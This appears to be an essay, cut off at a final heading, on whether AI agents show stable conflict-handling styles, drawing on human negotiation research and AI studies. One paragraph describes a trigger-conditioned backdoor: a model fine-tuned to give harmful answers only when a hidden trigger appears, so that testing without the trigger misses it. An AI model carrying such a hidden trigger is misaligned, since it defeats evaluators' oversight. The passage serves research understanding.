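# Whether AI Agents Handle Conflict in a Stable Way or as the Situation Dictates

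## Conflict handling, and four things "stable" can mean

Conflict handling is what a party does when it can have everything it claims only if another party gives something up. Management researchers have studied it in people since the 1960s. More recently, computer scientists have begun to study it in AI agents, which are mostly language models that software equips with tools and memory so that they can act towards a goal. Researchers in both fields ask whether a party carries its own way of handling conflict from one dispute to the next or whether the circumstances of each dispute decide what it does. In *Four Perspectives on Conflict Management*, Kilmann and Thomas (1978) sorted the theories of their day partly by whether they looked for causes inside the party, such as motives, attitudes and habits, or outside it, such as threats, incentives and rules. Theories of the second kind treated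 the parties as fairly interchangeable.

Suppose two agents at a company, one working for the research team and one for marketing, have to divide a budget of £100,000, and each team has asked for £70,000. The research agent could compete by insisting on its full £70,000 and threatening to go to the finance director. It could accommodate by letting marketing have £70,000 and taking the remaining £30,000, compromise by proposing £50,000 each, or avoid the conflict by leaving marketing's messages unanswered and the budget undivided. It could also collaborate by asking what the money is for, discovering that both teams plan to buy the same £40,000 customer survey, and suggesting they buy it once, so that both plans fit within the £100,000. Unlike in a compromise, neither team gives up anything it needed.

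Researchers usually place these five conflict modes on two axes. Robert Blake and Jane Mouton introduced the scheme in a 1964 book on management, calling the axes "concern for production" and "concern for people." Kenneth Thomas recast them as assertiveness, the attempt to satisfy one's own concerns, and cooperativeness, the attempt to satisfy the other party's. In *Developing a Forced-Choice Measure of Conflict-Handling Behavior*, Kilmann and Thomas (1977) describe competing as assertive and uncooperative, accommodating as unassertive and cooperative, collaborating as high on both axes, avoiding as low on both, and compromising as in the middle. They had already turned the scheme into a questionnaire, the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument of 1974, in which respondents choose, from each of thirty pairs of statements, the one that better describes them.

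Thomas and Kilmann used pairs of statements because people like to think of themselves as collaborators. In *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument*, Kilmann recalls that when managers ranked Blake and Mouton's plain descriptions of the modes, over 90 per cent put themselves highest on collaborating, while their subordinates experienced them very differently. So he and Thomas paired statements that people rate as about equally flattering. Language models also lean towards collaborating, at least in writing. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) put Indonesian value dilemmas to a range of models without offering answer options, and had another model sort the replies into the five modes. Most of the models produced collaborating replies, often more than 75 per cent of the time, whereas human answers were spread more evenly. But a model gives up nothing by writing a collaborative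 answer to a dilemma, so the answer is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a budget to defend.

Identifying which mode a party is using in a live dispute takes more care. An even split may be a compromise or the result of a failed attempt at collaboration, so a researcher needs the record of the exchange as well as the outcome. A party can also change modes halfway. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a negotiation over camping supplies in which an agent asked what each side needed and proposed the best available split, then accepted a worse one when its counterpart threatened to walk away.

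Researchers can also impose a mode. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), simulated disputants with a compromising strategy had a success rate of 95 per cent, against 93 per cent for those with a collaborating strategy. But collaborators had the highest satisfaction score of the three groups at 57.7, followed by compromisers at 55.7 and avoiders at 49.6. The mode therefore makes some difference to how a simulated dispute ends, but an experiment that imposes the mode doesn't show which one the model would adopt by itself.

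### What counts as a conflict

Definitions of conflict vary. The textbook chapter *Conflict and Negotiation* follows Hocker and Wilmot, who define conflict as an expressed struggle between parties who need each other, over goals they see as incompatible or resources they see as insufficient. *Managing conflict for effective leadership and organizations* adopts Deutsch's definition, which requires only incompatible activities. Other writers have defined conflict by hostility. For AI agents, it is convenient to leave feelings out, since an experimenter can establish what two agents claim without settling whether either feels anything. A conflict then exists when two or more parties make claims that cannot all be satisfied in full, and each can affect what the others get.

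Bartos and Wehr express such a clash in numbers. A wife wants four children and her husband wants none. Having four children is worth 10 to her and −3 to him, while having none is worth −8 to her and 4 to him. Either outcome leaves one of them below zero.

In a conflict, an AI agent usually presses a claim that somebody has assigned to it, such as getting the research team its £70,000. Assertiveness then means pressing that assigned goal, which doesn't require assuming that the model has interests of its own.

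A model that receives contradictory instructions faces a different problem, because it has nobody to bargain with and no claim of its own to press. If one instruction demands plain language and another demands technical language, the model still has to produce some text. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested cases in which the two instructions carried equal authority. One instruction dominated in 45 per cent of responses, and the model compromised in 30 per cent, kept the two demands separate in 23 per cent and refused in 2 per cent. Some of these terms overlap with the conflict modes, but the axes of assertiveness and cooperativeness do not apply, because assertiveness needs a concern of one's own and cooperativeness needs a counterpart. The 30 per cent is therefore not evidence of how models bargain.

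### What counts as the same agent

Any claim that an agent behaves consistently depends on what counts as the agent. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines an agent as a model together with its harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and on its own it remembers nothing between calls. The harness, in the broad sense, is everything around the model: the software that calls it repeatedly, carries out its requests to use tools, manages its memory and instructions, and determines when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" therefore means evaluating the harness and the model together.

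An agent's instructions matter as much as its software. A personality prompt is an instruction to act as a person with stated traits. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built these prompts from adjectives. Each simulated disputant received fifteen, three for each of the five broad traits psychologists commonly measure (agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness), with "very" or "a bit" in front to set the strength. Two copies of one model then played the buyer and the seller in a bitter dispute over a sports jersey. The researchers ran 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with a Claude and a Gemini model.

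Whether the study covered three agents or hundreds depends on what counts as an agent. There are three if each model is an agent, but far more if an agent is a deployed system, meaning the model with its instructions, tools and memory, because every new profile then makes a new agent. If a model concedes readily under an "agreeable" prompt and stubbornly refuses under a "disagreeable" one, the first definition implies that one agent changed its behaviour in response to a cue, while the second implies that two agents differ and each may be stable. A company that fixes its prompt will mostly care about the deployed system. Somebody who wants to know whether training has given a model its own disposition has to vary the prompts and see which behaviour stays the same.

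### The prisoner's dilemma

Many of the experiments replace a full dispute with a small game, most often the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, and neither knows the other's choice. Each can cooperate or defect. In a common version the points are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

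Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player who cares only about their own points in a single round should therefore defect, whatever they expect the other to do. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game changes the calculation, because a player can respond to a defection by defecting in a later round. Steady cooperation is also the best joint arrangement, because two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points each per round, less than the 3 each gets when both cooperate. Experimenters usually report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player cooperates.

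The game is popular because it is easy to run thousands of times and easy to score, but it reduces five modes to two choices. Players cannot split the difference, walk away or look for a customer survey that both teams need. Cooperating lowers a player's own score by 1 or 2 points and raises the other's by 3 or 4, so a player trying to build a profitable partnership and one who simply gives way will make the same choice. A high cooperation rate could therefore reflect either collaborating or accommodating, which can lead to very different results in a dispute over money.

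### Four meanings of "stable"

Repeatability is the most basic of the four. An agent's conduct is repeatable if it does the same thing when the same situation runs again. Language models may not, because they normally pick each piece of text partly at random from likely continuations. Anthropic therefore recommends several trials of every task. If an agent concedes in a proportion p of independent runs, the chance that three runs all end the same way is p³ + (1 − p)³. That chance is 52 per cent if the agent concedes in 80 per cent of runs, and 25 per cent if it concedes in half of them. A single run of a dispute can therefore be very misleading about what the agent tends to do.

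The other three meanings compare different situations. For example, agents A, B and C might each face three disputes, one with a colleague over a budget, one with a client over a delivery date, and one with a rival over a price. An experimenter runs each dispute many times with each agent and records the percentage of runs in which the agent concedes. The figures in both tables are invented.

Table 1. Concession rates (per cent)

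| Agent | Budget | Delivery date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 10 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Level stability means that an agent shows the same amount of a behaviour in different situations. No agent in Table 1 has it. Every agent's concession rate falls by 60 points between the budget dispute and the price dispute, and the dispute accounts for far more of the variation than the agent does. Rank-order stability means that agents keep their order relative to one another even if all their rates change. The agents in Table 1 have this fully, since A concedes most and C least in every column. Someone who has watched the three agents argue about a budget can therefore predict which one will concede most on price, but not how much it will concede.

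Studies of people can provide evidence on one of these without settling the other. Kilmann and Thomas had 86 graduate students complete their questionnaire twice, four weeks apart, and the scores correlated at .64 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. Such a correlation doesn't detect a shift that everyone shares. If every student had scored two points higher on competing the second time, the correlation for competing would have been the same. The .64 is therefore evidence only about whether the students kept their rank order over time, and it supports that only moderately.

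The same paper also has evidence on level. Graduate students who answered with their teachers in mind rated themselves lower on competing and collaborating, and higher on avoiding and accommodating, than a separate group who answered about people in general. The groups were not strictly comparable, but the differences are in the direction one would expect when students face someone with authority over them. Because different people filled in the two versions, the comparison cannot show whether the student who is most combative with friends is also the most combative with a professor.

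Table 2. Concession rates (per cent)

| Agent | Budget | Delivery date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In Table 2, agent A mostly gives way to the colleague and holds out against the client, while B does the reverse. Averages alone would make all three agents look identical, because every agent averages 50 per cent, as does every dispute. Rank order doesn't show the difference either, since A concedes most over the budget and least over the delivery date, B does the opposite, and all three tie over price.

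Profile stability means that such a pattern of "if this situation, then that behaviour" recurs when the situations recur, so one round of disputes cannot establish it. If the experimenter repeats the disputes and A again scores near 80, 20 and 50, the pattern is characteristic of A. If A scores 40, 60 and 55, the first result was probably due to chance. Averages can hide real patterns. In *Silent Arbitration*, the responses that took a side split almost evenly between the two instructions overall, 52 per cent to 48, but for particular pairs of instructions they consistently favoured one.

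C in Table 2 has perfect level stability, since its rate is the same in every dispute, but it is also as unrepeatable as an agent can be, because its choice on any given run is a coin toss. An agent that always conceded to colleagues and never to clients would be fully repeatable within each dispute but would behave very differently between them.

Everyday talk about conflict styles does not distinguish between these meanings. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Styles and Bargaining Styles* reports negotiation scholar G. Richard Shell's view that a person's natural style stays fairly stable over time, and also notes that people may adopt different styles depending on the situation. Both can be true, because a person may behave very differently from one setting to another and still be more accommodating than their colleagues in each.

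The ambiguity can cause disagreements. Suppose a purchasing manager and a risk officer both read Table 1. The manager has to choose one of the three agents and wants the one that concedes least. C concedes least in every dispute, so she calls the agents' behaviour stable. The risk officer has to set aside money for what agent A might give away. A concedes in 80 per cent of runs in one dispute and 20 per cent in another, so he calls its behaviour unstable. Both accept all nine numbers, and further runs that confirmed them would not settle the disagreement, because she is using "stable" to describe the agents' rank order and he is using it to describe one agent's level of concession.

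## The trait view: a preferred way of handling conflict

The purchasing manager who chooses agent C because it concedes least in every dispute is reasoning as trait theorists do. They hold that an individual has a preferred conflict mode and carries it from one dispute to the next. The view rests on three premises:

1. An individual uses one mode, or a particular mix of modes, more than other individuals do, and this holds for disputes of different kinds.
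2. A researcher can measure the preference before a dispute begins, either with a questionnaire or by observing earlier disputes.
3. The measurement predicts what the individual will do in a new dispute with a new opponent.

The trait view requires rank-order stability but not level stability, because trait theorists don't claim that anyone acts the same way everywhere. One of the premises can also be true when the other is false. People might differ consistently in how they handle conflict even though no questionnaire captures the difference, and much of the human evidence suggests this.

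### Answers to questionnaires

In 1984 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Lawrence Soriano asked people to judge ways of resolving conflicts described on paper, some between individuals, some between organisations and some between countries. Tong and Chen (2008), in *Intercultural sensitivity and conflict management styles in cross cultural organizational situations*, report that individuals were quite consistent in their modes of resolving conflict, both within each of these domains and across them. They cite this as evidence against the theory that people respond to each conflict according to the situation. Sternberg and Diane Dobson returned to the question in 1987, for conflicts between individuals.

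Sternberg sorted responses into his own categories rather than the five modes. *Sternberg's Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict* (1990) reanalysed some of his data and found that the two dimensions Thomas had identified beneath the five modes also underlie Sternberg's categories. The integrative dimension concerns how much the parties gain between them, and the distributive dimension concerns who gets it. One of Sternberg's styles, involving outsiders, has no counterpart in the five modes. It was interpreted in the reanalysis as a "Pyrrhic victory" that scores low on the integrative dimension. The shared dimensions make it plausible that the consistency Sternberg found extends to the five modes. But his evidence consists of answers on paper, which had no consequences for the people who gave them.

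If a preferred mode is part of someone's personality, it should correlate with the broad traits that psychologists already measure. *Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Factors and Conflict Management Styles* (Antonioni, 1998) surveyed 351 students and, as a check, 110 managers on both. Agreeable people reported more collaborating and avoiding and less competing. Extraverts reported more collaborating and competing and less avoiding. *Predicting interpersonal conflict resolution styles from personality characteristics* (Wood and Bell, 2008) tested 288 students at Colorado State University on every mode except compromising. Agreeableness and extraversion each helped predict scores on all four modes.

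Tehrani and Yamini published a meta-analysis in 2020. Their dataset, *Personality traits and Conflict resolution styles*, covers 20 studies with 5,337 participants. People who favoured collaborating, compromising or accommodating tended to score higher on agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, with correlations between .05 and .36. Agreeable people also tended to favour the two unassertive modes, avoiding and accommodating, with correlations of .14 to .21. The direction of some links was uncertain beforehand. Tehrani and Yamini hypothesised that extraverts avoid conflict more, although Antonioni had found that they avoid it less.

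These correlations are real but small. If a trait correlates with a mode at .36, the top of the range, and both scores are normally distributed, someone in the upper half on the trait has a 62 per cent chance of being in the upper half on the mode, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. At .05 the chance is under 52 per cent. Measuring narrower traits improves prediction a little. *Agreeableness and Conflict Management Styles* divided agreeableness into parts such as compliance, modesty and straightforwardness, and found that in 621 people agreeableness and its parts explained between 4 and 23 per cent of the variation in conflict styles. Critics of trait psychology have emphasized correlations of this size, and its defenders reply that averages over many occasions would correlate more strongly.

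Even the small correlations may overstate the link between personality and conflict style, because the same person fills in both questionnaires. A respondent who thinks of herself as considerate will tick "considerate" on the personality form and "I try to meet the other person's wishes" on the conflict form, whether or not she is considerate in an argument. *Personality, motives, and conflict strategies in everyday service encounters* (2008) partly avoided this problem. Participants responded to a conflict over a service, and the researchers classified the responses into strategies instead of asking participants to rate their own conflict behaviour. They found no direct link between personality and strategy, although responding to a scenario is very different from having a real argument.

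### What people do with different partners

In 2008, Hillary Anger Elfenbein, who studies negotiation, and her colleagues looked first for consistency in what negotiators achieved, without assuming that any known trait explained it. Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* reports that nearly 150 MBA students formed groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with every other member of the group, each time in a different simulation, such as a merger or the purchase of a car. The researchers scored how much value each student claimed and created.

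With everybody facing several partners, a researcher can divide each score into parts. In the usual method, the social relations model, the score of negotiator i against negotiator j is

score(i, j) = m + a(i) + p(j) + r(i, j)

Here m is the average score of everyone, a(i) is how much more than average i usually gets, and p(j) is how much more than average j's opponents usually get. The remainder, r(i, j), is the part of i's score against j that these three terms don't explain. Suppose sellers make £500 on average, Ana usually makes £60 more, and people who sell to Ben usually make £40 less. The model predicts £520 when Ana sells to Ben. If she makes £570, the extra £50 comes either from something about the two of them together or from luck.

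Consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in scores, far more than personality questionnaires have ever explained. The Program on Negotiation notes that these differences affected counterparts' reactions as well as negotiators' own behaviour. Some of the 46 per cent may therefore come from people whose opponents reliably do well, so the figure does not measure how consistently people pursue their own interests.

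If each pair meets only once, researchers cannot separate the effect of the pairing from luck. Having the pair meet again doesn't solve the problem because, as WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018) explains, people's earlier meetings affect all their later ones. Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, therefore had participants negotiate one-to-one while, elsewhere, their twins negotiated with the twins of the same counterparts. If Ana does unusually well against Ben, and Ana's twin does unusually well against Ben's twin, luck is an unlikely explanation.

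In these distributive negotiations, where one side's gain was the other's loss, the pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For subjective results, such as how satisfied people felt, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing. Twins are imperfect copies, so the method probably misses some of the pairing's effect, which makes the economic result harder to reconcile with the trait view. Past earnings are therefore an incomplete guide to choosing a negotiator, because they also depend on whom she faced. With AI agents, the same experiment needs no twins, because an experimenter can delete both agents' memories and run the pair again.

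Earnings are also a poor guide to conflict mode, because one negotiator may earn £570 through threats and another may earn the same by finding a trade that suits both sides. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft (2023) therefore coded a comprehensive set of behaviours in groups of four, in which each member negotiated with the other three. They found "extensive actor effects", meaning that people behaved similarly whoever they faced. They also found moderate partner effects (some people drew similar behaviour from all their counterparts), and the two sides of a negotiation tended to behave alike.

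This is the best human evidence here for the first premise, because it concerns how people acted towards more than one opponent. But the study defines consistency as behaving alike when placed several times in the same situation, so a negotiator who threatens three different partners may still be gentle in a quarrel over holiday dates. The study also doesn't vindicate the questionnaires. It describes research on personality in negotiation as decades of null and inconsistent findings, and presents its own results as a reason for optimism about finding dispositions that predict outcomes.

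### A "cooperative phenotype"

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand also varied the task. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and reported in 2014 that those who cooperated in one economic game tended to cooperate in others. They called this inclination to give something up for others' benefit a "cooperative phenotype".

In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) tested the idea on over 7,000 people, from a panel drawn from the Norwegian population and further samples from Sweden, Austria and the United States. In the dictator game, participants decided how much of 2,000 kroner to give to a stranger. In the public goods game, group members decided how much of 1,000 kroner to put into a pool that the researchers enlarged and shared out. Some participants also played a prisoner's dilemma in which they could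 win up to 1,200 kroner. The researchers paid real money to a few participants drawn at random.

Norwegians who gave more in the dictator game also tended to contribute more in the public goods game, with a correlation of .22. The correlation was .31 in the American sample, but only about .12 in Sweden and .13 in Austria. Among the Norwegians, the prisoner's dilemma correlated at .13 with the public goods game and at .05 with the dictator game, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The prisoner's dilemma, which is the game researchers most often use to test AI agents, was therefore among the weaker predictors of how generous a Norwegian would be in another game.

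The evidence over time is stronger. Reigstad and colleagues classed people who gave nothing in both early games as defectors, those who gave part of their money as cooperators, and those who gave everything as super-cooperators. About four months later, average cooperation was around 30 per cent among the defectors, 50 among the cooperators and 60 among the super-cooperators. The corresponding American defectors had cooperated at 21 per cent. The groups kept their order, although 30 per cent is a lot for people who had given nothing.

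The paper also reports a stability score for each person, which is 1 minus the absolute change in average cooperation between the two waves. Someone who moves from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 0.7. Scores were above 0.67 for 70.8 per cent of responses and below 0.33 for 7.5 per cent. But this score measures level stability, and it can be perfect even when no trait exists. If everybody gave half in both waves, everybody would score 1, with no differences between people. The lasting order of the three groups is better evidence for the trait view.

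*Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* later found the pattern in an English-speaking sample outside the United States and Europe, with substantial stakes and players who interacted in real time. Two general preferences, one for cooperating and one for punishing, captured behaviour across a large set of games. The evidence suggests that people differ somewhat in how readily they pay to benefit others, and that the difference lasts for months. It does not establish that they have a preferred conflict mode. The recipient in a dictator game cannot press a claim or affect what the dictator gets, so the game involves no conflict. A generous dictator may still bargain stubbornly when somebody demands the money.

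### Why a trained model might have a trait

A language model might seem more likely than a person to have a preferred way of handling conflict. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text, and these normally stay fixed once the developer releases the model. The model uses the same weights to write the research team's budget proposal and a supplier's price offer. A dispute doesn't change them, whereas a person may still be sore from the last dispute when the next one starts.

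Developers also try to give their models a constant character. *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how Anthropic trained its Claude models towards traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model wrote messages relevant to a trait, produced several replies to each, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted the character. Anthropic then used the rankings for further training. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2026, the model can adapt its tone to the setting, but its underlying values and personality should stay constant, as an actor's do from role to role.

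These documents are evidence of what Anthropic wants, but only tests of behaviour can establish whether it succeeded. Even complete success would not determine an agent's conflict mode, because an honest and curious negotiator can hold out for £70,000 or settle for £50,000. A constant character can also make conduct vary, since an agent that always tries to serve its user well may have good reason to compete over a price and accommodate over a delivery date.

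Researchers have also looked for traits inside models. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to display a trait and under instructions to suppress it, averaged the activations in each case, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, and pushing the activations along it made the model display more of the trait. They did this mainly for malice, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts. Further training that made a model more sycophantic, for example, also tended to shift its activations along the sycophancy direction.

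That last finding is what the trait view would predict, because it suggests that training can move a model's baseline. However, the researchers also found that prompts shift the activations along the same directions, and that the position just before the model begins its answer helps to predict how strongly the answer will display the trait. As a rough sketch, a model's position on a trait in a given conversation is

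position = baseline of the model + shift due to the context

Finding a direction establishes that the scale exists. The trait view also requires that models have different baselines and stay in roughly the same order despite the shifts. A direction found in one model is not enough to establish either. Sycophancy is also related to accommodating but distinct from it, since a model can flatter its user while bargaining hard with a supplier on the user's behalf.

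In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the helpful-assistant character that developers train models to adopt. They extracted activation directions for hundreds of characters from three open models and found that these varied mainly in how closely the character resembled the usual assistant. Conversations about coding kept the models close to the assistant character, while conversations with emotionally distressed users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away from it. The existence of a default character favours the trait view, but the subject of a conversation can move a model away from that character even when nobody asks it to play a part.

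A default that every model shares would not be a trait in the full sense either. Most of the models in *Pancasila-Dilemmas* wrote mainly collaborating answers. If that tendency carried over to real disputes, it would help predict what models in general do but give the purchasing manager no reason to prefer one model to another.

The step from "one set of weights" to "one tendency" is the weakest in the argument. The weights fix a rule that turns a context into probabilities for what comes next. That rule could lead the model to concede in 80 per cent of budget disputes and 20 per cent of price disputes just as easily as in half of each. Fixed weights guarantee that the same text, with the same settings, yields the same probabilities each time, but not that the probabilities in one dispute relate in any particular way to those in another. That relation depends on how widely the model generalises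 from its training.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that such lessons can spread very widely. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then also gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions unrelated to code, which clearly illustrates a general disposition. They also trained another version to write flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. That version gave harmful answers when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise, so anyone who tested it without the trigger, on however many topics, would have concluded that it had no such disposition.

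## The situational view: cues decide

Situationists believe that how people act in a conflict depends more on the opponent, the stakes, the balance of power and what the occasion is called than on who they are. A model that gives harmful answers only when a trigger appears in its prompt is an extreme case of this dependence on the situation. To predict whether the research agent will press for its full £70,000, a situationist would first ask whether the finance director is backing marketing, whether the research team could manage on £50,000, and whether the first message announced a "negotiation" or a "planning session", and only then look at the agent's record in other disputes.

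The situational view makes two claims, and the first can be true without the second. The first is that circumstances change agents' behaviour a lot. Table 1 supports this, but it also fits the trait view, because the agents keep their order. The second claim, which trait theorists reject, is that the order is unreliable too, so knowing which agent conceded most in one dispute does little to predict which will concede most in the next.

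### Mischel's argument from low correlations

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody would notice. Children might mark their own tests, report their own scores in an athletic contest, or handle coins that nobody seemed to be counting. Many who cheated in one setting were honest in another, and correlations between different tests of honesty averaged only about .2 to .3. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is largely a set of separate habits, each tied to particular situations.

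The psychologist Walter Mischel drew on these results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the book that began the person–situation debate. In the studies he reviewed, measures of the same people's behaviour in different situations rarely correlated above about .30, and personality questionnaires predicted behaviour no better. He made an exception for intelligence. If behaviour in two disputes correlates at .30, someone who pressed harder than most people in the first has a 60 per cent chance of doing so in the second, rather than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of the correlations between personality and conflict mode in Tehrani and Yamini's meta-analysis are no higher than .30, and choices in the Norwegian prisoner's dilemma predicted generosity in other games even less well.

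Low correlations count against rank-order stability, but they don't show that situations determine behaviour. A correlation of .30 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation between people (.30 squared). Some of the other 91 per cent comes from mood, luck and careless measurement rather than the situation. To measure the situation's effect, a researcher has to change the situation and compare behaviour.

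### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross changed the name of a game while keeping its rules and payoffs the same. Stanford undergraduates in one experiment and Israeli military pilots in another played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Half of each group was given a name for the game that suggested the stock market, and the other half a name that suggested a community. At Stanford, the names were the "Wall Street Game" and the "Community Game". Beforehand, the students' dormitory residential assistants and the pilots' instructors, who knew the players, judged how likely each was to cooperate in the first round.

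According to the blog entry *Paper* (2012), a reader's summary of the article, these judgements did not predict who cooperated, while the Community name raised first-round cooperation by 30 to 40 percentage points or more in both groups. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists a difference of 34.6 points among 48 players in its table of such experiments. Writers who cite the experiment usually give the cooperation rates as about two thirds under the Community name and one third under the Wall Street name. Cooperation fell in later rounds, as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher in the Community Game. The judges also underestimated the name's effect, changing their forecasts by only 15 to 20 points even when the researchers drew their attention to it.

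The name therefore affected cooperation more than reputation did, but the experiment is weaker evidence against traits than it first appears. With 48 players, it could easily have missed a moderate effect of reputation. If 24 players with a good reputation had truly been 25 points more cooperative than 24 with a bad one, the usual statistical test would have missed the difference more often than not. The residential assistants may also have judged the players poorly, since they can know who is considerate in a shared kitchen without knowing who cooperates with a stranger for money. The result is strong evidence against level stability but says little about rank order, because each player saw only one of the two names. The students who were readiest to cooperate under one name may also have been the readiest under the other, as in Table 1, and the experiment could not have detected this.

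Later experiments found smaller effects. By the same tabulation, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found a gap of 18.5 points among 448 players, and Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*, found one of 10.7 points among 204. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015), who compared "Community" with "Banker", found 8.9 points less cooperation under the Community name, though with only 52 players. Weighted by the number of players, these three results average about 14 points, well under half of the original 34.6. None exactly replicates the original, because each used a single round. Still, 14 points seems a better guess than 35 for the effect of the name alone in the prisoner's dilemma. Results are even more mixed in games with more than two players.

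### What a name changes

The evidence mostly suggests that a game's name changes what players expect of each other rather than what they want. Ellingsen and colleagues also ran a version in which one player moved first and the other saw the move before choosing, and there the name made no difference. If "Community" made people want to cooperate, it should have increased cooperation in that version too. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) examined a repeated game in which some players moved before others, and found higher contributions under the Wall Street name. That difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs about one another.

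People also make their own associations when a game has no name. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, asked Americans how much of 100 units they would put into a pot that the experimenter would double and divide equally among four people. Those who read about "The Teamwork Game" offered 57 units on average, compared with 41 for "The Paying Taxes Game". In another group, which read about the game without a name, 61 per cent said it clearly reminded them of teamwork. They offered 56 units, while the rest offered 45. In both groups, people who expected the same from others offered similar amounts whether or not they had teamwork in mind. The money in these decisions was hypothetical. When Eriksson and Strimling paid some participants for their decisions, the gap between the two names shrank to 8.7 points and narrowly missed statistical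 significance.

The same word can have opposite effects on different people. Dufwenberg and colleagues ran one experiment in Switzerland and Germany and called it a "community experiment" for some participants. The Swiss contributed more under this name and the Germans less, probably because *Gemeinschaft*, the German word for community, has bad historical associations in Germany and good ones in Switzerland. The effect of a cue therefore depends on what people associate with it, so a researcher can't predict the effect from the cue alone.

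Wording also matters in games that look more like a dispute. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other turns the proposal down, neither gets anything. *Human behaviour through a LENS* (2024) describes an experiment in which Eriksson and colleagues told some responders that they could "reject the proposer's offer" and others that they could "reduce the proposer's payoff". The money was the same either way, but responders turned down low offers more often when the option was called rejection, probably because rejecting an unfair offer feels more legitimate than reducing someone's payoff.

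The effect of a name can also depend on whether partners punish defection. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) labeled the buttons "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some players and "A" and "B" for others. After each round, players could spend some of their own money to fine their partner. The moral labels made players more willing to fine partners who defected, but increased players' own cooperation only in the experiment where partners also fined them for defecting.

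All of this concerns words, but the situational view also covers power and stakes. In *Choice of Conflict-Handling Strategy* (2006), Callanan, Benzing and Perri presented people with written conflicts in different contexts and found that the mode they chose depended on the context. Sternberg and Soriano found that their participants were quite consistent across conflicts on paper. The two findings can both be right if nearly everyone gives way more readily to a boss but the most combative people remain the most combative.

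### Strong and weak situations

Personality affects behaviour in some situations but not in others. Nearly everybody stops at a red light, so stopping there doesn't show whether a driver is bold or cautious. At a yellow light, bold drivers tend to speed up and cautious ones tend to brake. Psychologists call this difference situational strength, meaning how clearly a situation signals the wanted behaviour and how strongly it pressures people to comply. Mischel gave the idea its modern form in 1973. He considered a situation strong to the extent that everyone interprets it the same way and expects the same response to be appropriate, the rewards for that response are adequate, and everyone has the skills to produce it.

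Later researchers divided a situation's strength into four parts: how clear the cues are, how far they agree with each other, how tightly outside forces limit a person's choices, and how serious the consequences of the decision are. Suppose the finance director announces that any team asking for more than £50,000 will get nothing. The announcement is clear, nobody contradicts it, and the penalty is severe. The research and marketing agents will both ask for £50,000 whatever their dispositions, so an observer would learn nothing about either. If the director had written only "please sort this out between you", the agents' dispositions could have affected how they acted.

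If this idea is right, personality should predict behaviour better in weak situations than in strong ones. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009) compared occupations and found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better where the work left people more freedom. But the prediction sometimes fails. Maaß and Ziegler (2017) found that strong cues did not weaken the link between narcissism and self-promotion. The reasoning is also circular if researchers call a situation strong because everybody behaved alike in it, and then use its strength to explain why they did. To avoid this, they have to measure the clarity of the cues and the size of the penalties separately from the behaviour.

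By this standard, neither the Wall Street Game nor the Community Game was a strong situation. If the usual figures are right, about a third of players in each went against what the name suggested, which leaves plenty of room for differences between people, even if residential assistants could not predict them. Other labels may leave less room. In an experiment with 188 people, *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* first measured how much weight each person gave to another's earnings. This measure was most closely related to contributions when the game was called the Community Game. Under the Wall Street name, people seemed to disregard this preference.

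### Averages and single disputes

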